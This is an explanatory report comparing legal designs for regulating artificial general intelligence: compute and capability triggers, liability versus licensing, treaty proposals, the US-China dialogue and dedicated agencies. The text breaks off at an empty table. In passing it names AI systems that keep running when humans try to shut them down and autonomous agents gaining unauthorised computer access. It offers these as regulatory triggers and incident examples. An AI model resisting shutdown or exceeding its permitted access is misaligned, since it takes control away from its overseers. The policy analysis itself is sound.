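# Legal designs for regulating artificial general intelligence, compared with treaties and dedicated agencies

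## What a law on artificial general intelligence has to settle

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence exceeds human ability across most of these tasks, and some bills define it broadly enough to include AGI. Since the 2010s, lawyers and AI researchers have proposed governing such systems through treaties, an international organisation or a dedicated national agency. Later, more detailed designs include caps on computing power, a criminal ban on superintelligence, government-licensed private verifiers, strict liability (liability without proof of carelessness) backed by insurance, and legal rights or duties for the AI systems themselves. A binding European Union statute already covers the most capable general-purpose models. Most of the US designs were still bills or academic papers in December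 2026.

Neither definition works well as a legal test. A court would need to know which cognitive tasks count, how many of them make "most", and whether the human in the comparison is an average adult or a specialist. A developer would need to know this before it spends money on training, when there is no finished model to test. So legislators rarely write AGI into a statute. Instead, they attach legal duties to a proxy that an official can measure and that tends to go along with AGI or with danger.

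A US executive order has made the terminology more confusing. Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence". The phrase already had a technical meaning, as Croxton noted in *'Super Intelligence'* (2026). For now the new term has the same meaning as "artificial intelligence" in existing federal law, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), so it covers ordinary software. Only Congress can enact a new statutory definition, but the president's science adviser had until late November to send him a draft, which the order does not require anyone to publish.

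### Proxies and what they miss

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs while training a model, is the proxy with the longest record in AI law. By a common rule of thumb, it equals six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable internal values) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations. Adding two trillion tokens brings the total just above 10^25, the threshold the EU uses to identify general-purpose models that may pose "systemic risk". A developer can calculate this figure before training starts, and an official can check it against records of which chips were used and for how many hours.

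The case for using compute as a proxy rests on scaling laws, the observed tendency of models to improve as developers train them with more compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes compute thresholds as simple and clean, though imprecise. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a model's capabilities are an imperfect guide to its risk, and that compute is an even less direct one. A training run can exceed the threshold and still produce a mediocre model. A developer can also get a strong model while staying below the threshold by training it to copy a larger one, by fine-tuning a model that somebody else trained, or by letting it compute for longer on each answer.

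Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) cites the researcher Sara Hooker's objection that compute thresholds may quickly become obsolete, and later events support her at least in part. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, no known model had crossed 10^26 operations in February 2025. Developers have since trained past that number, so a law that used it would have gone from covering nobody to covering real companies without being amended. Whether that is a fault depends on the threshold's purpose, since a drafter may have wanted to spare the models of 2025. Heim and Koessler also mention a different kind of compute threshold, which applies to anyone who possesses computing infrastructure. It covers a data-centre owner who trains nothing, but it also covers the hardware on which finished models run.

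A model's tested capabilities are a more direct measure of the danger. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the executive order of 2 June, covers models based on their advanced cyber capability, and the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides from classified tests which systems count as "covered frontier models". The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, uses criteria such as an ability to speed up AI research or to keep running when a human tries to shut the system down, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

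A capability test detects only the abilities its designers look for. A cyber threshold would miss a model that is poor at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen, and it would cover a model that hospitals and banks use to find holes in their own software. Results also depend on how hard the testers try and which tools they give the model. No one can test a model until training is well under way, so a capability trigger alone cannot settle whether a developer may start.

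A third option is the size of the developer, measured by revenue or spending. Auditors can check this from a company's accounts, and it spares universities and small firms. Used alone, it would burden a large retailer that has developed only a modest model, and it would miss a small team that modifies a powerful model whose weights (the trained parameters) are available for download. A revenue measure would also miss a new laboratory that has billions from investors but no sales.

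Some proposals would instead regulate systems that combine autonomy with generality. On this view, the danger arises when one system has both, unlike a chess program, which acts without supervision but only plays chess, or a question-answering model, which covers many subjects but takes no action. This definition is probably the closest to what people mean by AGI, and it is also the hardest to draft. It could cover an office assistant that books travel and repairs code, which is autonomous and general to some degree, but would miss a narrow system for designing toxins. A customer can also turn a question-answering model into an agent by connecting it to other software, so a model may come under the law only after its developer has finished working on it.

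Drafters can combine these proxies. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* assigns compute and capability thresholds different functions, so neither replaces the other. A law could use a compute threshold to decide which developers must test their models, then use the results to decide what happens next. This seems the most defensible use of compute, because a developer whose model is wrongly flagged would only have to pay for testing. It would not catch dangerous models that fall below the threshold and go untested.

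### The parts of a legal design

The proxy supplies only the trigger. For example, an imaginary statute might forbid anyone to train a model with more than 10^26 operations without a licence from a national agency. Violators would be fined, and the statute would apply if the training took place in the country or if customers there could use the model. The trigger is the number of operations, and the duty-holder is whoever trains the model. The duty is to get a licence before training, which is a form of prior approval. The agency is the decision-maker, the fine is the sanction, and the conditions on where the model is trained or used set the territorial reach.

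Changing any one of these parts can change the law substantially. If the trigger is release to the public, the statute doesn't cover internal use (a developer's use of an unreleased model inside the company). If the duty falls on data centres, the agency deals with firms that own large buildings and cannot easily leave, but those firms may know little about what their customers are training. The decision-maker could be a minister, a jury or a private verifier. The sanction also matters, because a rich developer can treat a fine as a cost of business, whereas an emergency order (a temporary government order to stop or restrict a model) removes that option. Crowell & Moring reports that Representative Jay Obernolte's FRONTIER Act, a House bill of June 2026, would let the Secretary of Commerce issue such an order against development, deployment or internal use that "presents an imminent catastrophic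 risk".

### Control before harm and control after it

Officials or legislators who use a licence or a ban decide in advance which conduct is too risky, and the state can punish a breach even if nobody is hurt. If the law relies on damages instead, a court orders a firm to pay after it has caused harm, and the prospect of paying gives the firm a reason to be careful beforehand. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1984) identified four factors that bear on the choice between regulation and liability: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether it can avoid being sued, and what each system costs to administer.

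If a firm understands its own activity better than officials do, that is a reason to prefer liability. A court does not need to know in advance which precautions are worth taking, because the firm has to pay for the harm it causes and so has a reason to work that out itself. AI developers usually have this advantage in knowledge, since they see a model during training and choose what to tell outsiders. But governments also have some knowledge of their own, such as classified information about cyber threats, and no developer has any experience of an AGI accident.

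The ability to pay and the chance of escaping suit both pull towards regulation, and a line of algebra shows how they combine. Let H be the harm, A the assets a firm can lose, and q the chance that a victim sues and wins. If the harm happens, the firm can expect to pay

q × min(H, A).

That equals H only if the victim is certain to win and the firm can cover the whole loss. A firm whose assets fall short is judgment-proof, meaning it pays nothing for harm beyond A, and in an AI catastrophe H could exceed any company's assets. The chance q may also be low, because victims would have to trace the harm to a particular model and then to the developer, the customer who deployed it or the stranger who altered it.

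Liability is usually cheaper to administer than regulation, because courts act only after something has gone wrong, while a regulator has to pay its inspectors every year. With AI, the comparison depends on whom the law covers. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) points out that few companies train frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the limit of current capability), while a great many deploy them. Supervising the trainers is cheap relative to the stakes, but supervising every deployer would not be.

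Shavell's factors do not show whether liability or regulation is better suited to AGI. His companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), similarly found that using both is generally better for society than using either alone, because regulators lack perfect information and injurers may avoid suit or be unable to pay. The framework covers only accidents after which courts still function and money can still compensate somebody. It also leaves out foreign competitors and the possibility that the controlling authority is itself a danger.

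### Eight criteria

A comparison of AGI laws therefore needs Shavell's factors and some others.

1. Timing: how early the law can intervene. The possible moments run from before training to a court judgment years after the harm.
2. Coverage of training and internal use. A law that begins at release leaves out the months in which only the developer's own staff and software agents use the model.
3. Expertise, which is Shavell's knowledge factor applied to whoever decides, be it an agency, a judge or an insurer. Access counts along with skill, since an able inspector who sees only a company's own summary learns little.
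4. Incentives: whether a developer gains from being careful or merely from looking careful. A verifier whose fees come from the developer, for example, has a reason to be lenient.
5. Enforceability. Can someone detect a breach, prove it and impose a sanction that hurts? Inability to pay, escape from suit and administrative cost all belong here.
6. Cross-border reach. Model weights travel as files, and a developer can train in one country and sell in another.
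7. Ability to adapt, or who can change the trigger and how fast. An agency can revise a number sooner than the parties to a treaty can renegotiate it, but it can also weaken the number sooner.
8. Cost of error. Officials may let a dangerous model through or block a useful one. This criterion also includes concentrated power: a licensing system can entrench the few companies that hold licences, and a body with sole control of AGI could do great damage if it fell into the wrong hands.

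The criteria conflict. Most obviously, the earlier officials intervene under a law, the less evidence they have and the more likely they are to make a mistake.

The list leaves out political feasibility because it can change suddenly without changing the merits of a design. The midterm elections of November 2026 gave the Democrats at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). These are clear majorities for the Congress that sits from January, but they fall short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto. The roundup also reports that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte, her Republican co-author.

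### The voluntary baseline in the United States

Any new federal statute would come on top of two voluntary arrangements. Several states have binding rules on transparency and incident reports, and Crowell & Moring notes that Illinois also requires safety audits. In the June order, Trump gave agencies 60 days to design a framework with AI developers. A developer may ask under this framework whether a model still in development counts as a covered frontier model. It may then give the government access for up to 30 days, with no minimum, before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners, and it may help choose those partners. The order contains no penalty for developers that do not take part, and it expressly rules out any reading that would authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits, though that clause does not bind Congress.

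Outsiders had little way to judge how the framework worked. On 9 September, advocates were still asking the president to publish it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

The other arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, a single page that Trump signed with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Each company undertakes to maintain four layers of control:

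- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and keep them from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes problems

Because the Accord covers training, it applies earlier than a rule about release would. Its weakness is that each company chooses its own auditor and faces no sanction for a breach. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the Accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The signatories accept only that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps", according to the text quoted in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*.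 They also promise to meet regularly to set standards, which Crowell & Moring thinks may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

Courts could still give the Accord some legal force. Arnold & Porter expects that voluntary commitments like these can, over time, shape expectations of reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed. In a negligence suit, a victim's lawyer could then ask why the defendant had no outside auditor when six of the industry's largest companies had promised to use one.

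## International organisations and treaties

A national law has little reach over a model trained abroad. A country can control what customers within its borders buy, but its inspectors cannot enter a foreign data centre, and a developer that dislikes strict rules at home may train elsewhere. Lawyers proposed international rules for AI years before the current models existed. Later authors have tried to work out how states could check that others follow such rules.

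### Early proposals

In *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law* (2013), the lawyer Grant Wilson grouped AI with bioengineering and nanotechnology. No treaty dealt specifically with the catastrophic risks of these technologies, so he proposed one. It would rest on the precautionary principle, under which governments need not wait for scientific certainty before acting against a serious danger. A body of experts would advise the parties, and the treaty would provide for laboratory safeguards, binding rules for scientists, oversight of scientific publications and public access to information. These tools suit biology better than AI, because pathogens are kept in laboratories that inspectors can visit. Nobody in 2013 used training compute as a legal trigger, so the experts would have had to work out which AI projects were dangerous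 without it.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Erdélyi and Goldsmith, 2020) proposes an International Artificial Intelligence Organization, an intergovernmental body that would bring governments, companies and academics together to discuss policy and would write standards for national lawmakers to draw on. Erdélyi and Goldsmith want the body to be intergovernmental because national rules are too limited in reach to deal with effects of AI that cross borders. If two countries regulate the same product differently, a firm that sells in both may struggle to comply with both sets of rules. Governments also have little ability or willingness to control the effects of their rules abroad. Erdélyi and Goldsmith want the organisation to engage governments early, because it is politically difficult for them to abandon policies they have already adopted.

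Erdélyi and Goldsmith propose an international AI organisation that would start informally in a neutral country, with non-binding recommendations, guidelines and standards, and might acquire stronger powers later. They compare hard and soft law on six trade-offs. Hard law, in a definition they take from the international relations literature, is precise and binding, and it gives a third party the power to interpret and enforce it. Soft law relaxes at least one of those features. Several of the trade-offs favour hard law for AI, since violations will be difficult to detect and states will be tempted to cheat because AI changes their relative power. They still favour starting with soft law because states guard information about technologies that affect their security, disagree about what to regulate, and cannot foresee many of the problems. A binding treaty would also take a long time to negotiate,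 and harmful applications would spread in the meantime.

Starting with non-binding standards is a political concession, since their own analysis suggests that effective control will eventually need collective enforcement. A cautious government can copy a non-binding standard, but the standard won't restrain a government that expects to gain by ignoring it. By 2020 the two had also accepted that a new body was not the only option, because the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), UNESCO and the Global Partnership on AI, a French-Canadian initiative, had all begun work that might serve the same purpose.

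### Certifying states instead of firms

Robert Trager and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, found a way to put pressure on reluctant states without giving an international body power over companies. Their scheme, jurisdictional certification, works in this order:

1. States set up an international AI organisation and agree on minimum standards for the oversight of civilian AI.
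2. Each state writes those standards into its own law, and its own regulator supervises the firms.
3. The organisation checks whether the state's laws and supervision meet the standards. If they do, it certifies the state, not any firm or model.
4. Certified states ban imports of goods whose supply chains embody AI from uncertified states. They may also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to those states.
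5. The organisation can make these trade restrictions a condition of certification, so each new member adds to the pressure on those outside.

The idea borrows from the International Civil Aviation Organization, which audits how well governments oversee their airlines, and the Financial Action Task Force, which publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering. Banks are warier of dealing with the listed countries. Both bodies need to know only whether the national supervisor is competent. An AI organisation of this kind could therefore stay small, and developers would show their trade secrets only to their own government.

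If a car-parts maker in an uncertified country used an unsupervised model to design its products, customs officers in a certified country should turn the parts away, but they could not detect the model's use by inspecting the parts. They would have to rely on paperwork about how the maker designed them, and the maker would have a strong incentive to omit the model. An export ban on chips is easier to apply because chips are physical objects with few manufacturers.

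How well trade pressure works also depends on who applies it. If the United States, China and the EU all joined, few countries could afford to stay out. If one of the three stayed out, the others would have to give up a great deal of trade to enforce the rule, and they might well find reasons to certify that country anyway. Erdélyi and Goldsmith warn more generally that when powerful states coerce weaker ones, the resulting legal changes are at best symbolic and do not last. The scheme also covers only civilian AI, so a government could train an AGI in a military programme without losing its certificate.

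### A draft treaty to halt superintelligence

The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose halting progress towards superintelligence until developers can build it safely, which might take decades. They want the halt to begin before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research. They concede that governments do not yet have the political will for it.

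The draft treaty defines superintelligence as an AI with such superhuman abilities that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. An inspector can't apply that test to an unfinished model, so the draft presumes that unauthorised training above the treaty's limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. The treaty limits compute, although Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit capabilities.

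| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | The state reports the run in advance, and US and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing |
| Above 10^24 | Ban |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 | Ban |

The ban begins at 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU threshold, above which developers only take on extra duties. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. The drafters count between 50 and 100 models trained above the limit by mid-2025. The ban would let people keep using these models, since many have public weights that no government can recall, but would forbid heavy modification. A technical body could authorise larger training runs for activities such as medical technology, self-driving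 vehicles and safety evaluations.

An Executive Council and a Coalition Technical Body would run the treaty. The council would start with only the United States and China as members and act by consensus. The technical body, which would sit below the council, would track chips, monitor training and define the boundaries of forbidden research. Its director-general could change the compute limits at once if delay would be a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Treaty limits can rarely be changed this quickly, though either country could block a permanent change.

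#### Chips

A ban on large training runs is hard to enforce if inspectors don't know where the computers are. Each state would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, widely used Nvidia AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and bring it into a declared facility. States would update their register of clusters at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Companies could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are.

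The number 16 comes from calculating how long a run would take on that many chips. At 8-bit precision and half of its theoretical speed, an H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, so 16 of them perform about 1.6 × 10^16. At that rate, a hobbyist with a small undeclared cluster would take a little over seven days to reach 10^22 operations, where monitoring starts, and about two years to reach 10^24, where the ban starts. Someone might instead link several small clusters, so the definition also counts chips in different places if fast connections join them or if they work on the same task.

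New chips are easier to track than old ones. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them. Inspectors would track each AI chip from fabrication to installation. Parties could normally sell chips to each other but not to countries outside the treaty, which would give those countries a reason to join. Sales of chip-making equipment, even between parties, would need the agreement of the whole council, because a country could build up its own factories and then withdraw.

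Once inspectors have located the chips, they need to check how they are being used. The draft allows for resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of a sample of declared work to see whether the results match. Training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could also require slow cables. If inspectors cannot tell permitted from forbidden use, the operator has to switch the chips off. Devices built into the chips might eventually allow remote checks, but the drafters expect good ones to take two to five years to develop.

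#### Research

The most intrusive articles restrict research on better ways to train general-purpose models, on spreading training over scattered computers, and on improving the design and manufacture of AI chips. The technical body would classify such research as prohibited or as controlled, which means that a government must monitor it. Nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited work. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal if it did not advance general abilities.

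The case for these restrictions rests on an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three every year. After *t* years, a model equal to one that now takes 10^24 operations would need only

10^24 / 3^t.

The compute needed to train a model that the treaty originally banned falls to 10^22 operations in a little over four years. Sixteen H100s could then train it in about a week, and no inspector would be monitoring them. The technical body could keep lowering the limits, but eventually it would be policing home computers. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, may have cut the required compute by a factor of seven on its own.

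Each state would need an agency to penalise forbidden research. US and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this monitoring is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff in total. Restricting research would face legal obstacles in the United States, where the constitutional guarantee of free speech largely protects scientific publication. Scher and colleagues cite the "born secret" doctrine, which treats certain nuclear information as restricted from the moment anyone writes it down, but American courts have never settled whether that doctrine is constitutional, and the government dropped the 1979 case that might have decided the question.

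#### Inspections and breaches

A party with credible information about a secret project could request a challenge inspection. The inspection could go ahead only if the United States and China both agreed and the country under suspicion had approved the inspectors. The host country would then have to open the site within 24 hours of the council's call. No country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

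The consensus rule is a serious weakness because it lets each of the two most important parties block an inspection of itself. The draft takes challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. The draft provides some alternatives to inspection. The United States and China would each run their own verification effort with satellites and intelligence services, and the technical body would have to give both of them everything it learned. Whistleblowers and their families could claim asylum.

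A state accused of a breach has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions". The last could include pre-emptive action against a project to build superintelligence, which the draft justifies as self-defence under Article 51 of the United Nations Charter. Many international lawyers would object because Article 51 refers to a state's rights "if an armed attack occurs", and a training run is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense.

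### The Council of Europe convention

Governments have already concluded a binding treaty on AI, though it has little in common with this draft. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe can join, and the United States signed on the first day, under President Biden. Signing does not oblige a country to carry out the treaty. The country must also ratify it, and the treaty must be in force, which requires five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members.

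The convention applies to uses of AI that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, and it contains no compute threshold. It binds states, which must make sure that their public authorities, and private firms acting for those authorities, respect principles such as transparency, accountability and non-discrimination. States must also address risks from the rest of the private sector, but they can choose between applying the convention's obligations to companies and taking "other appropriate measures". A developer of frontier models therefore has no duties under the convention itself, only under whatever national law its government adopts.

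The exemptions are the part of the convention that matters most for AGI. A state need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, although those activities must still comply with other international law and respect democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence. It also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. In practice, these exemptions leave out most training and internal use, and any government project to build AGI for military or intelligence purposes.

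Enforcement is similarly light. Parties report their actions to a conference of all the parties, and each must have a domestic oversight mechanism, but there are no international inspectors or penalties. Each party must also assess for itself whether certain uses of AI require a moratorium or a ban. The convention may help a citizen whose government denies a benefit because of an algorithm's output, but it was not designed to stop a dangerous training run.

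### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, which would have to lead a treaty like the 2025 draft, have started talks with a much narrower scope. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. China described it as a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. Its foreign ministry said it respected the American wording but did not adopt the term, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

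On 11 November the Russian state agency Sputnik reported that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had said the work had begun (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Besides the warning channel, Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The exchange would be useful to engineers in both countries, but it would not commit either side to test anything.

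Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said that before the warning channel could work, each government would need a domestic system that makes large AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. Triolo thought a likely trigger was an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country, while Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If the channel focused on such harm, a break-in that caused no visible damage might go unreported, even though it could be the earliest sign that a developer had lost control of a model.

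Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks includes this agreement, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted, so neither country could hold the other to it.

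In the same week, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and Global Times reported that two Chinese ministries objected. The presidents were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September summit's results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear.

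By December 2026, the two governments had a dialogue and a plan for a hotline, but no agreed limits on training and no inspections. These steps would fit the start of the staged approach that Scher and colleagues recommend, which begins with confidence-building and transparency, as many arms-control agreements did. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill in Congress, would go further by instructing the US government to seek international agreements.

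### Evidence on whether treaties work

*International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects* (Hoffman et al., 2022) reviewed 224 studies of treaties' effects and pooled the results of the 82 higher-quality studies in a meta-analysis. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, while those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, maritime affairs and security mostly did not. Supporters of an AI treaty often cite successes such as the Montreal Protocol, which phased out most chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but a few chosen successes prove little because hundreds of thousands of treaties exist.

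Of the treaty design choices the review examined, only enforcement mechanisms showed potential to make treaties in the weaker fields more effective. On that evidence, the Council of Europe convention looks unpromising because it has neither trade rules nor penalties, and so does the soft start that Erdélyi and Goldsmith recommend. Jurisdictional certification and the 2025 draft look more promising because both impose consequences for defiance.

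I would not generalise the finding much further than that, because the studies compare treaties that governments chose to sign.

Governments tend to join agreements they already mean to keep, and they may accept strong enforcement mainly where they expect few breaches. This makes it difficult to tell how much compliance results from enforcement and how much from existing willingness. Trade treaties may also work because every party gains from compliance year after year. A ban on superintelligence would require the parties to give something up, and enforcing it with trade penalties would not provide the same recurring gains. The Montreal Protocol is an encouraging precedent, since it restricted trade with countries that stayed outside and nearly every country joined. However, manufacturers had found substitutes for the banned chemicals, whereas nobody has a substitute for AGI that would offer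 a government the same military and economic advantages.

### Detection, defection and speed

Critics doubt that inspectors could find a secret project. The reply in the 2025 draft is strongest for large data centres. A site with 100,000 H100s draws so much power that it is hard to hide. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000, but are unsure about 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. The treaty would still require states to declare clusters of far fewer than 100. To find these small clusters, the draft relies on sales records, police powers and whistleblowers, all of which work badly if the government itself is hiding the chips.

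Research is even harder to detect. A few people with ordinary computers might develop a method that needs far less compute, and satellites would not reveal their work. The drafters answer that most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs, and that a ban on funding and publication would slow the rest down. This is plausible for an open scientific community, but less so for a small team that works for a state and believes its rivals are doing the same research.

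Defection is a problem even when it is visible, because a country could announce its withdrawal, take control of the data centres on its territory and start training AI models. Scher and colleagues considered destroying existing chips, after which a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using current AI, though this shortens the warning time. The council could lengthen it by capping the production of new chips. Other states would also find it easier to disable computers in a few known places.

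Sanctions or a strike might deter a small country. Neither is a very credible threat against the United States or China, which are both nuclear powers, so between those two the agreement depends on whether each thinks that cheating would pay. Suppose a government expects a secret project to end in catastrophe with probability p and otherwise to bring it a strategic gain G. If catastrophe would cost it L, and it ignores the chance of being caught, cheating looks attractive when

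(1 − p) × G > p × L.

If p is 10%, the loss must be more than nine times the gain to act as a deterrent. The drafters would say that human extinction easily meets that condition, and they argue that even a 10% risk should be enough to persuade governments. A leader who puts p at 1%, or who expects a rival to build superintelligence anyway, could reach the opposite conclusion. Much of the disagreement about treaties is therefore about how dangerous superintelligence is. Some legal scholars hope to make cheating harder by designing AI agents that refuse to help a state break its treaties. This is one of the proposals to place legal duties on AI systems.

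The remaining objection is that treaties take too long to negotiate. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before they signed the START treaty on nuclear arsenals in 1991. If the compute needed for a given ability kept falling by a factor of three a year, it would fall almost 20,000-fold in nine years, and a single H100 chip could match a 10^24 FLOP training run in about 14 hours. The trend may not last that long, but even a treaty negotiated in half the time would take effect under very different conditions. Scher and colleagues reply that governments can start with less demanding steps, and that having a finished draft would save time if leaders suddenly became alarmed.

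The drafters also acknowledge that delay could make their design obsolete. It controls training and mostly leaves the use of existing models alone, because in August 2025 those models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence by themselves. Once a model can do much of the work of AI research, inspectors would have to watch what people ask it to do as well as how developers train its successors. This monitoring would be far more intrusive, and they warn that reliable verification might become impossible.

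Some critics fear the treaty would do more harm than its failure, since it would give governments new powers to track chips and question scientists. Scher and colleagues accept that a state could abuse these powers but consider the alternative worse, because whoever controlled an aligned superintelligence might gain unrivalled power with little public oversight. They suggest narrow mandates, transparency and multilateral control as safeguards. But their draft provides little multilateral control, since only two governments hold vetoes and other countries can vote on the council only if those two admit them.

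## A dedicated national agency

An AI treaty would still need national officials to carry it out. Trager and colleagues' certification scheme, for example, works only if each country has a competent regulator for the international body to assess. Three American lawyers proposed such a regulator between 2014 and 2017 but disagreed about its powers. Ryan Calo wanted it only to give advice, Matthew Scherer wanted it to certify AI systems but not ban them, and Andrew Tutt wanted it to be able to keep a product off the market.

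### Calo's advisory commission

In *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission*, published by Brookings in 2014, the University of Washington law professor Calo argued that the government could not keep borrowing NASA engineers to inspect cars. He started from the case of Toyota, whose drivers had reported that their cars accelerated unexpectedly, sometimes with fatal results. Congress told the Department of Transportation to look for an electronic cause. The department's road-safety agency lacked the expertise to untangle the cars' software and hardware, so it turned to NASA, whose engineers found no electronic fault. Calo gave other examples of officials who struggled with unfamiliar technology. Nevada's first law on driverless cars defined them so broadly that it covered ordinary cars with crash-avoidance systems, and the legislature had to replace the definition.

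Calo's Federal Robotics Commission would begin with a handful of engineers and lawyers. It would fund research, advise other agencies and lawmakers, and file briefs in court cases that depended on complex software. It would make no rules at first, since Calo thought it unwise to subject such a young industry to a general enforcement regime. He conceded that existing bodies, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, could in theory do the same work. But he expected spreading expertise across agencies to make less sense as robots became more important, and he thought a small advisory body could later grow into a regulator.

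Of the eight criteria, this design would help only with expertise. Developers would have no duty to show the commission anything, so its engineers could warn about a dangerous unreleased model only if the developer let them see it.

### Scherer's certificate

Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, asks which parts of regulating AI suit a legislature, an agency and a court. He assigns the legislature questions of value, such as how much public risk is acceptable and whether machines should ever take over certain military decisions, because voters can remove legislators who answer them badly. But legislators are poor judges of technical detail and have little time to learn. Scherer cites the Democratic Party's campaign committee, which advised new members of Congress to spend four to five hours a day on fundraising and outreach calls. Legislators can leave the details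 to an agency and take the power back if the agency does poor work.

An agency can hire specialists, investigate on its own initiative and act before anyone is hurt, while a court has to wait for a lawsuit. Courts are good at establishing what happened in a particular accident and dividing the blame among several companies, but they learn little about the technology as a whole. Juries hear about the product that injured the plaintiff but seldom about the people who benefited from it. Plaintiffs' lawyers pick cases that are likely to pay, which may not involve the most dangerous systems, and a party with enough money can usually find an expert to support its position.

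Scherer's proposed Artificial Intelligence Development Act divides the work accordingly:

1. Congress creates an independent agency and sets its purpose, which is to ensure that AI is safe, secure, subject to human control and aligned with human interests.
2. The agency's board defines AI, though Congress must ratify the definition because it determines how far the agency's power extends. The board also publishes the standards for certification.
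3. A developer tests its system in a closed environment. The agency's rules might forbid network connections, robots or anything else that could let the system affect the outside world.
4. The developer applies for a certificate and hands over the complete source code, the test results and any other information that bears on safety. Agency staff then run their own tests.
5. If the system meets the standards, the agency certifies it, perhaps only for certain uses. New versions go through a shorter review.

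A developer may skip all this and sell an uncertified system, but it then faces a harsher liability rule.

| | Certified system | Uncertified system |
|---|---|---|
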